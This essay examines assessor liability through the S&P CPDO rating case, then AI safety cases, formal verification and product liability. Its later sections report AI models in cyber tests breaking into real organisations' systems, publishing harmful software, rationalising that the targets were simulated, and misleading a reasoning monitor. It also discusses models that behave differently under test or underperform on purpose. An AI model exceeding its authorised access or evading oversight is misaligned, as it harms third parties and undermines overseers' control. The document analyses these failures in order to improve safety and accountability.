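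The bank ABN Amro invented the product, a *constant proportion debt obligation*, in 2006. People who bought these notes were in effect selling insurance against large companies failing to pay their debts. The yearly price of such insurance is called the *spread*, which rises when markets expect more failures. Traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Each dollar invested in the notes could insure up to 15 dollars of debt. Every six months, the old insurance contracts were closed and new ones opened at the current price.

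At a spread of 36 basis points, 15 dollars of insurance earns 5.4 cents a year. If the spread suddenly rises by half a percentage point, the existing contract pays 7.5 cents a year less than a new one would for about five more years, and getting out of it costs about 34 cents of the original dollar. The new contract's higher income means the notes can recover if the spread falls back. But if their value dropped below 10% of the original investment, they closed permanently and the investors lost nearly everything. ABN Amro itself compared the strategy to doubling your bets after losing at a casino.

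S&P rated the notes by simulating possible ten-year histories of the spread, generally 100,000 of them. To earn AAA, the highest rating, the notes had to fail in fewer than 0.728% of these histories. The histories were random, but a few fixed inputs controlled them, including the starting spread, its long-term average, how quickly it returned to that average, and its *volatility*, which determines how far it can move at any moment. S&P used a volatility of 15%, but Jagot (2012) found in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* that the actual average since the underlying market indices began was 28% or 29%.

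Large rises in the spread are far more likely at 28% volatility than at 15%. If yearly changes in the spread follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with no pull back towards the average, the chance that the spread has at least doubled after a year is about one in 500,000 at 15% volatility and about one in 150 at 28%. S&P's model did pull the spread back, so its own figures would have been different, but it would still have greatly underestimated the chance of the big rises that could ruin investors.

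### How S&P came to use 15%

ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and had a good idea of how S&P would model the notes. It looked for inputs that would produce a AAA rating and pressed S&P to adopt them. These inputs included a volatility of 25% and a long-term average spread of 100 basis points, nearly double the historical average. In the model, a higher average spread made the notes look safer, because they earned more for the insurance. A higher spread is also a sign that more companies may fail, but the model did not link spreads to company failures.

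S&P had used a volatility of 35% for another product based on the same indices and at first wanted to use the same figure here. With the bank's other inputs, that would have ruled out a AAA rating. In five written messages, ABN Amro told S&P that the actual volatility had averaged 15%. S&P believed this and did not calculate the figure itself. Jagot could not establish how the bank had arrived at the 15%.

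S&P's rating committee rejected the average spread of 100 basis points as too high. It decided to model lower spreads with a volatility of 15%, because it thought those were the real market conditions. This corrected one optimistic assumption but introduced another. The committee settled on an average spread of 40 basis points for the first year and 80 for the other nine. S&P knew that the notes would miss AAA with two years at 40, and Jagot found no rational basis for choosing one year over two.

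By October 2006, S&P had decided that the volatility should be 25%, and ABN Amro had calculated that it was really 29%. S&P nevertheless treated the notes at the centre of the case as a copy of an earlier series and rated them AAA on 31 October without modelling them. A senior analyst who had worked on the ratings wrote that "they had nothing to do with the model".

S&P's original belief in the 15% figure was an honest but careless mistake. The later rating is much harder to excuse, because Jagot found that S&P knew it lacked reasonable grounds for it. The case is therefore weaker authority for punishing an assessor who never learns of its error.

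### What a competent agency would have done

Jagot asked whether a "reasonably competent ratings agency" could have given the rating, not whether it had turned out to be wrong. The expert witnesses agreed that such an agency had to test the notes under both reasonably expected conditions and exceptional but plausible ones, but that agencies could reasonably differ about method and about how extreme the conditions should be. An assumed volatility of 15% satisfied neither requirement, because actual volatility had already been higher. Jagot added that a competent agency would have calculated the volatility itself, which S&P could easily have done.

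The AAA rating also had almost no margin for error. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as S&P had them. The first two rows concern the notes the councils bought, and the last two concern the first version of the product.

| S&P's input | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of 15% | 25%, the figure S&P had since adopted | Not AAA |
| Starting spread of 36 basis points | 29.4, the actual spread on the day of the rating | Not AAA |
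| One year at the lower average spread | Two years | Not AAA |
| A 7% benefit from the way prices vary with a contract's length | No benefit | Below investment grade |

S&P had also left out a cost that could arise when an insured company's credit rating fell. Potential investors asked about this omission before the councils bought their notes, but ABN Amro decided not to raise it with S&P for fear of opening "a can of worms".

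Hindsight may influence a court that judges an assumption after a disaster. That risk was small here because the alternatives in the table were available when S&P rated the notes. The global financial crisis caused the spreads to widen, but Jagot considered long periods of widening an inherent risk of the notes, which their rating should therefore have taken into account.

Her test is harder to apply where no data exist. S&P could calculate volatility from market prices, but no one had data on how quickly airline pilots respond to an unwanted command while several alarms are sounding. A certifier that accepts such an assumption untested can argue that checking it would have required an expensive experiment. When courts decide what reasonable care required, they consider both that expense and how many people could die.

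### How the courts divided the loss

The councils' adviser, Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), bought notes worth A$45 million and sold about A$16 million of them to 13 councils in New South Wales. S&P cut the rating in February 2008, and the notes closed that October. The councils got back less than 10% of their money. LGFS had already sold its remaining notes to its parent company at a loss.

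Jagot held all three companies responsible. ABN Amro had given S&P a false figure and knew of most of the flaws in the rating. S&P had not checked the figure. LGFS had misdescribed the notes to the councils and concealed its own conflict of interest, since it needed products like these to replace its shrinking deposit business. She divided the losses as follows:

| Loss | S&P | ABN Amro | LGFS |
|---|---|---|---|
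| The councils' losses | One third | One third | One third |
| LGFS's loss of about A$16 million on notes it had kept | Half | Half | None |
| A$3.2 million that LGFS had paid to settle with an insurer for which it bought similar notes | One third | One third | One third |

The appeal changed the practical effect of the first row. Jones Day's *Conflict Over Proportionate Liability Laws in Australia* (2014) explains that the councils had won on several legal grounds, and that Australian law divides damages by fault for only some of them. For a claim based on false statements, the councils could recover their full damages from any one defendant. Australia's High Court confirmed this reading in another case in 2015.

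Suppose the councils had lost A$15 million and LGFS had gone bankrupt with no insurance. Under a strict three-way split, the councils could not have recovered A$5 million of that. Under the appeal ruling, S&P or ABN Amro would have had to cover that share. That rule protects victims, but it also encourages them to pursue whoever has the most money. Australian governments introduced division by fault in 2004 because an auditor who was 10% responsible for a loss could end up paying all of it.

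### When an assessor owes care to people who did not hire it

On appeal, S&P accepted that its rating was flawed but argued that it had owed the investors no duty of care. Its contract was with ABN Amro, not the investors. Common-law courts are cautious about imposing such duties when a loss is purely financial, meaning that it does not result from injury or property damage. As Gageler, Gordon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mallonland Pty Ltd v Advanta Seeds Pty Ltd*, a person who carelessly causes such a loss is ordinarily not liable for it, even if it was foreseeable.

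The classic reason comes from an American case about auditors. Touche, Niven & Co. certified that the company Fred Stern was worth $1,070,715 at the end of 1923, but it was insolvent. According to Quimbee's *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, the auditors knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to banks and other creditors. Ultramares, a lender, relied on it and lost its money. Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, rejected the lender's negligence claim because auditors would otherwise risk liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He still let Ultramares pursue a claim for fraud, which could cover auditors who certified accounts without genuinely believing them.

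Cardozo had allowed a negligence claim nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*. The seller of a shipment of beans had hired a public weigher, who overstated the weight on his certificate. The weigher knew the buyer would pay according to the certificate, so he owed the buyer a duty of care even though the seller had hired him.

Britain's House of Lords drew a similar line in *Caparo v. Dickman* in 1990. Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity and then taken the company over, relying on audited accounts that allegedly showed a profit where there had been a loss. The Lords held that a duty of care requires foreseeable harm, a sufficiently close relationship, and circumstances in which imposing the duty is fair, just and reasonable. The law required the audit to help shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to help investors decide whether to buy shares. The auditors therefore owed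 Caparo no duty.

S&P was more like the weigher than the auditors, because the purpose of its rating was to inform potential buyers of the notes. S&P did not know the investors' names, but it could work out from the size of the issue and the minimum purchase that there would be at most 80 of them, as Clarke and Edwards (2014) note in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*. The notes also had a fixed ten-year life. The appeal judges therefore rejected the argument that S&P faced unlimited liability. They also stressed that neither the councils nor LGFS could have reproduced or checked the rating themselves.

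Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) points out that S&P's duty covered only its opinion on the credit risk of the notes, not whether they suited a town council. A certifier could make the same distinction. If it assessed only a car's brakes, it should not be liable for a fault in the steering.

Clarke and Edwards doubt that an English court would have reached the same result. They think investors who cannot assess the risk of default should pay an adviser who can, or buy something else. But the councils had dealt with LGFS for years and trusted it to act in their interests, and LGFS could not check the rating either. European Union law has allowed investors to sue rating agencies since 2013, but only if the agency broke certain rules intentionally or with gross negligence, and investors must show that they relied on the rating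 reasonably. S&P's failure to check the figure might not have counted as gross negligence in the early months, but its decision to rate the later notes without modelling them probably would have.

*Mallonland* suggests how an assessor might limit its duty in Australia. Farmers had bought sorghum seed that was contaminated with a weed through the producer's carelessness. The High Court, which by then included Jagot, unanimously rejected their claim. The producer had promised only 99% purity on the bags and stated there that it accepted no liability, so it had not taken responsibility for the farmers' losses. S&P's standard disclaimers had not protected it, because it had still offered the AAA rating as its considered opinion that the notes' capacity to pay was extremely strong. A certifier that clearly states which assumptions it did not check would be in a better position, and the statement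 would also show buyers where to look for problems.

### When people are injured

For physical injury, courts start from nearly the opposite position, and a person whose carelessness foreseeably injures a stranger will usually owe that stranger a duty. American courts often apply section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law. It covers anyone who provides a service to a client and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect other people. A careless provider can be liable for the resulting physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that the client owed to the victim, or if the client or the victim relied on the provider's work.

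The councils in *Bathurst* had read S&P's rating, but a pedestrian hit by a driverless car has probably never seen its safety certificate. The third situation in section 324A solves this problem, which *Bathurst* leaves open, because it can be enough that the manufacturer relied on the certifier.

American courts have allowed several claims of this kind:

- In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court let a claim proceed against Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded.
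- In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval the shoes carried. She could sue for careless endorsement but not under strict liability.
- In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict for a man who had caught HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984. The association set standards for blood banks, and it had played down the risk and declined to recommend an available screening test.

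The blood-bank case comes closest to a modelling error, because the association accepted an estimate of the danger that was too low while the evidence was still uncertain. Courts elsewhere in the country have dismissed claims against standard-setting bodies, often because the bodies had no control over the manufacturers that used their standards.

Ship classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships and certify their condition, have done better in court. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the owner of a cruise ship that had sunk after hitting a rock. The owner had itself hired the society and was responsible for keeping the ship seaworthy. After the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002 and polluted the coast, the Spanish government sued the same society but lost in 2012 because it could not show that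 the society had been reckless.

English courts have treated damaged goods and injured people differently. In the *Nicholas H* case in 1995, the House of Lords held that a classification society owed no duty to the owners of lost cargo, although its surveyor had let a cracked ship sail. Three years later, in *Perrett v. Collins*, the Court of Appeal allowed a claim by a passenger injured in a home-built aircraft that an inspector had certified as fit to fly, although its propeller did not suit its gearbox. The passenger could not have examined the aircraft properly, while cargo owners usually have insurance and a contract with the shipowner. People hurt by a driverless car or a medical device are in much the same position as the passenger.

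### Whether liability would drive assessors away

The *Sundance* case also shows why assessors fear these claims. The classification society's fee was about $85,000, and the owner wanted $264 million, roughly 3,100 times as much. An assessor that typically charged such a fee would lose all its income if one job in 3,100 led to a payment that large. It would have to charge much more, limit its liability by contract or stop doing the work. A contract can limit what the client may claim, but it does not usually bind a stranger who gets hurt.

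Liability has led assessors to withdraw. In July 2010, a new American law increased rating agencies' liability for ratings included in the formal documents for a bond sale, and the major agencies refused to let companies include them. Another rule required the ratings for certain bonds, so new sales stalled until the regulator suspended it. In New Zealand, private building certifiers needed insurance to operate. After thousands of new homes leaked in the 1990s and early 2000s, insurers stopped covering claims over leaks and the private certifiers left the business. In the *Nicholas H* case, the Lords worried that classification societies facing liability might refuse to inspect the ships that most needed it.

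The assessors' complaint that liability is unfair is less convincing. S&P argued that the ruling would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees", but Jagot required only reasonable care and reasonable grounds. Calculating the volatility would have cost S&P little compared with the losses it might have prevented. Mondaq's *Rating agencies on notice after court finds S&P liable for investor losses* suggests that liability may lead to more rigorous analysis. The threat of liability is especially useful when the company being assessed pays the assessor, because it gives the assessor a financial reason to resist that company's preferred figures.

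Where the law requires a certificate, someone must still be willing to issue it. New Zealand's local councils have to inspect buildings whether or not they can get insurance. *Body Corporate No 207624 v North Shore City Council* describes more than 30 years of decisions holding that councils owe building owners a duty of care. After the private certifiers left, the councils remained, and local taxpayers bore much of the cost of careless inspections. A government that wants private certifiers to owe a similar duty would have to make sure they can buy insurance, or accept that the public will pay for some of their mistakes.

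## Safety cases and mathematical guarantees for advanced AI

S&P could have checked its false volatility figure against market prices. Developers of general-purpose AI systems often have no comparable record to check, because people keep finding new uses for the systems. Some developers have adopted safety cases anyway, and some researchers want to go further and prove mathematically that an AI system will do no harm. Both methods depend on a safety model.

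### How developers build a safety case for a general-purpose system

Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, decide what the system should do in it, and look for hazards. They write safety requirements and validate them by checking that they deal with every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work, and build and verify it. Finally, they write the safety case, which is the argument that the earlier work justifies calling the system safe.

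General-purpose AI makes most of these steps harder. Nobody understands in detail how a large trained model produces its output, so its behaviour is hard to specify and verify. The developer also doesn't know where customers will use the system, which leaves the first five steps to the companies that build products with it. A hospital can list what might go wrong if a chatbot summarises its patient records, but the chatbot's developer cannot do this for every hospital, bank and school. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers work out which general claims about their systems would most help the companies building on them.

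In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) sketch a safety case as a diagram in which a broad claim branches into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. The broad claim is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophe. The diagram then covers two hazardous events: the system helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or it deceives its developers about its aims. For each event, the developer must show what it did during development, at release and afterwards. For example, the developer might train the system to refuse dangerous requests, find that some still get through, and add another safeguard. A *risk owner* then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

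Feakins and colleagues complain that most published work on safety cases for advanced AI concentrates on the moment of release and in effect argues that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that tests such as firing birds into an engine are only one part of the safety argument. They also criticise a published example that went directly from test results to the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. The developer would have had to state its assumptions in that argument.

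Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose one approach to safety cases for all AI systems, from narrow tools to general-purpose ones. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They want each safety case to cover the whole system in its context, to be traceable, and to match the effort to the risk. Traceability lets investigators follow a failed claim back to the assumption behind it.

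### Three assumptions behind the tests

Suppose a developer claims that its AI system cannot break into a well-defended company network. It runs the system 300 times against a practice network, and every attempt fails. The developer can then be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, but only for that system, with those tools, on that network. To get from there to a claim about the real world, it needs further assumptions:

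| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The tests reveal what the system can do | Someone with better tools or instructions gets more out of it, or it performs badly on purpose |
| The test setting resembles real use | The system behaves differently when it detects a test, or attackers can try far more often than the testers did |
| The list of threats is complete | Someone uses the system for an attack that nobody thought to test |

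The number of attempts matters even if the measured rate is right. At a success rate of 0.1%, which the 300 failures do not rule out, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Developers can partly check the first assumption by paying skilled people to get the system to do as much as it can. The second is harder to check, because a system that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass every test it detects. No test result can establish the third. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

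A developer can also shorten the list of hazards by defining harm narrowly. An influential definition by Clymer and others counts only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a system that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it crosses that threshold, and who decides. Under this definition, a safety case could leave out a fault that repeatedly caused less damage.

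### What status these documents have

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are the companies' own policies for managing severe risks. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has since published sketches and templates for them. But Feakins and colleagues find no settled industry standards from which a developer could derive its safety requirements. British offshore oil and gas installations, by contrast, have needed a safety case by law since the 1990s.

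The main laws on advanced AI require less than a full safety case. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a report on each of the most capable systems. In it, the developer must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The description of those conditions is close to a list of assumptions.

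California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly and reasonably relied on a false assumption would probably not break that rule.

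Outsiders sometimes review these documents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked from the report alone and that Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But reviewers who see only a report can judge its reasoning much better than the facts behind it, and S&P's mistake was in a fact it had accepted from its client.

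### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing will never give enough confidence in very capable AI systems. They compare AI with bridges: about 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. They propose *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of methods with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It is a safety model in formal notation.
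- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the braking car, the world model would contain the physics of the car and the road, the specification would be that the car never hits an obstacle, and the verifier would check the stopping distance. The verifier can check each plan the AI system proposes before it is carried out, so nobody has to understand or prove anything about how the system produced it.

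Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if researchers could build it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the software |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, which people test against known science |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
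| 4 | Models formally verified as faithful simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the proof holds in every possible world |

One system can combine several levels of rigor, for example by describing its sensors very rigorously and the people around it more loosely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 agenda by a large international group of researchers, lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities but acknowledges that faithful simplifications of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

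The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A verifier cannot check whether the model does this, so if the model left out rain, the verifier would miss a danger caused by rain.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of an uncertain world model. Suppose that at each step, the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and that someone has proved a plan safe for n steps. The probability that the plan is safe in reality is then at least:

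(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this gives about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps. The evidence for ε has to come from outside the proof, as it does for any figure for how often assumptions fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal as an exception to most AI safety plans, which rely on weak methods such as trying to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the system. But they find that it covers only three of their eight steps: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verification. They consider hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall safety case the most important and failure-prone steps, and the proposal does not explicitly cover these. Engineers could add them, but the proof would not make them easier.

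### The objection that the world model is the weak point

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that guaranteed safe AI only shifts the problem to the world model, which someone must still show matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

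The hardest cases for formal proof are in biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who support this approach, have suggested requiring proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds replies that scientists do not know what all human DNA does, and that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A complete model would also need detailed measurements of a particular body, which nobody can make. Even a correct proof about a machine's design would not show that the actual machine matches the design.

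A proof's assumptions can fail even inside a computer, because proofs often treat the numbers in a program as exact, while computers usually round them. A June 2026 talk from Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean proof language, gives an example from *differential privacy*, a method that adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. The theory was correct for exact numbers, but a researcher, Ilya Mironov, broke the privacy of real programs by exploiting the rounding.

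The same talk describes a remedy called SampCert, a project that draws its noise from whole numbers, which a computer can store exactly, and supports this with more than 12,000 lines of proof. Amazon uses it in a commercial service. This worked because the designers could change the program to fit the theory. Engineers can sometimes do the same with machines, for instance by keeping people out of a robot's work area, but they cannot redesign the weather or a human body.

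### Conservative models, narrow uses and monitoring

Supporters reply that a world model can be imprecise and still give a true guarantee. It only has to be *conservative*, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen, along with some things that could not. For example, engineers can assume that a car's brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², rather than exactly 8, and prove the car safe for every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, so they would have the model allow a range of behaviour and the verifier check all of it.

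Choosing a cautious range works well when a number is uncertain, but it makes the system less useful. To cover ice as well, where the brakes might slow the car at only 0.5 m/s², the car would have to stay below about 20 km/h to stop within 30 metres. The method works less well when the model omits a factor, because engineers cannot choose a cautious range for something they haven't thought of.

The DNA proposal illustrates both limits. Its defenders say that a machine could check whether any of a virus's proteins would let it enter human cells, and refuse to make the virus if so. This is a much smaller problem than predicting everything the virus would do in the body, although the rule would also block some useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells. DNA can also encode a toxin, which a check designed for viruses might not detect.

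A second reply is to limit the proofs to fields that scientists understand well, such as managing an electricity grid or a supply chain. Some supporters accept that they could not write a safety specification for a chatbot, because almost any advice could harm someone. Limiting the proposal makes it more credible, but it leaves out systems that talk to people and work on open-ended tasks, which are the source of much of the worry about advanced AI. Proofs about narrower systems could still protect people indirectly from the more open-ended ones, for example by making the software that runs a power station much harder to attack.

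The third reply is to watch for departures from the world model while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues want parts of the model to be open to such monitoring. If the car's sensors show the wheels slipping more than the model allows, the car can switch to a simpler, slower way of driving. Monitoring is useful even when a system has been proved safe, because the proof assumes that the model is accurate and monitoring checks that assumption. Monitoring fails if the first sign of trouble is the accident itself, or if nobody measures the factor that has changed.

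Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then accurate world models must be possible. This is not very convincing, because a trained model can predict its surroundings well without containing any description that people could audit. Their better argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and building a formal world model at least requires people to write them down. Aircraft makers that use proofs under DO-333 already have to justify their assumptions.

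### Where verified software has gone wrong

Experience with verified software gives some idea of where such mistakes occur. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that run one service on several computers, so that it survives if one of them fails. Researchers had written machine-checked proofs for all three. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested the programs with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

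| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and operating system | 11 | The program expected every message to arrive whole, so a partial message crashed it |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, the tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not guarantee that a repeated request would run only once |
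| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers stay in agreement, although they spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Even mature unverified systems have many such bugs, so the proofs did remove a difficult kind of error. The 16 bugs they found were mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary between the verified program and everything else. The researchers built automatic tests for that boundary, which detected 13 of the 16.

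The study is nine years old and covered three research prototypes. But *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a file-compression program that fits the pattern, since both of its bugs were outside the proofs.

Cryspen, the company behind the cryptography library libcrux, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found bugs in the library's verified code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) replied with three, two in the mathematical specification of an encryption method and one in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation describes as complete. This is one side's account, and Symbolic Software was already in a public quarrel with Cryspen. If it is right, the two specification bugs are modelling errors, because the proofs compared the code with an incorrect description of the method. The third would be a gap in the proof itself.

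AI systems now readily produce machine-checked proofs, even of hard mathematical results, which removes much of the effort that once confined formal verification to small programs. But Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that an AI system may restate a problem in a form that is easier to prove, without showing that the new version means the same as the original. The proof checker will still accept the result, because the proof is valid for the new statement.

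An AI system could help engineers with some assumptions by proving a car safe under hundreds of different braking figures in an afternoon and showing which assumptions matter most. Someone would still have to measure the brakes on a wet road to find out which figures are accurate.

### The tests that were connected to the internet

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that a basic assumption behind some of its safety tests was false. Before the company releases its Claude models, it tests whether they can attack computer networks. In a typical exercise, the model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because it wants to know what the model can do without them. This is safe only if the exercise has no connection to the outside world.

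*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises, some of them built by the company Irregular, in which Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. In one run, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

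Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so reviewers who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. But a simple check, trying to reach an outside website from each test machine, could have revealed the open connection before the first run.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed and that it was collecting for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. A separate incident in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute did not involve the same false assumption, because the institute had deliberately given Claude internet access.

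### What Claude would do if the isolation failed

Relying on isolation alone also meant relying on Claude to behave well if the isolation failed. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the AI systems. Claude had been misinformed, and its written reasoning repeatedly described the outside systems as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

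Anthropic had reached its new view partly by restarting recorded runs from various points and changing the evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made no meaningful difference to the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the system that published the harmful software. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third system, used only for internal research, had stopped in the original run once it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the repeated runs.

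Anthropic concluded that the systems had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task, and had acted recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions and no goal beyond the exercise. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer systems did so about 30% of the time. Those percentages may not carry over to real situations, because the newer systems acted only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

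Anthropic's monitoring results matter for safety cases that treat several safeguards as independent. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One kind, which reviews an AI system's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion, that the environment was simulated. If a safety case assumed that the AI system and this monitor each fail independently once in 100 cases, it would put the chance of both failing at one in 10,000. But if the AI system's mistake always misleads the monitor too, the chance is one in 100. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

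Anthropic's usual testing before release had not revealed the problem. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and Anthropic's staff.

### Who owned the assumption of isolation

An assumption register would have needed only a short entry stating that no machine in this exercise can reach the internet and listing the person responsible, the date of the last connection test and the configuration it covered. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but neither Anthropic's July report nor Irregular's account explains what each company had expected the other to check.

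Irregular was in the best position to know the facts because it had built the environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the problem as a single test scenario that affected several of its customers. It also says that some tests need internet access to be realistic. Others were meant to run without it, so the two companies needed to agree on the setting for each test. Irregular has promised a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

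Irregular was also clearly responsible for a second assumption, that the fictional company in the scenario did not share its name with a real one. Its engineers normally check for this, but they missed an obscure website with that name. Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run, because someone can register a matching name after the test is written.

Anthropic was responsible for relying on the isolation. It decided to run Claude without the usual safeguards and presented an unverified claim to Claude as fact. It could have tested the connection itself without knowing how Irregular had built the exercise. Irregular should therefore answer to Anthropic for the faulty environment, while Anthropic should answer first to the organisations whose systems Claude entered, since they had no part in the test. Anthropic came close to accepting this when it said it was approaching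 the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement concerns repairs and does not admit legal liability.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It asked every partner that tests its unreleased systems with reduced safeguards to monitor the tests as they run and to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an AI system that cannot finish a task may look for a way around it. It also asked partners to tell the system "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and may lead the system to treat real computers as pretend ones.

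Tests should normally have no internet access, and under the new practices this setup "should be verified before every evaluation begins". The practices do not specify who should verify it. The partner presumably should, since partners commit to the practices, but Anthropic and Irregular had already run thousands of tests without either checking.

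## What product liability law says about a wrong assumption

Anthropic promised to fix its tests, as if it alone were responsible, but the organisations that Claude had entered gained no right to compensation from that promise. People harmed by a product usually seek compensation under product liability law. In the European Union, manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, and a new directive extends this to software. American courts more often ask whether the manufacturer was careless or could have chosen a safer design. The two systems mostly agree when a company ignored a known danger, and differ most when a careful company relied on an assumption that proved false.

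### What the new EU directive covers

The EU has had strict product liability since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by defining products to include software, whether it comes inside a machine or runs on a remote server. It also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. People who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but a carmaker that builds their code into a car is still liable for the car.

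The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, an official summary, explains that the directive concerns damage to natural persons, so companies cannot claim. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. Neither the organisations that Claude entered nor investors who lost money on a badly rated product could have claimed under it.

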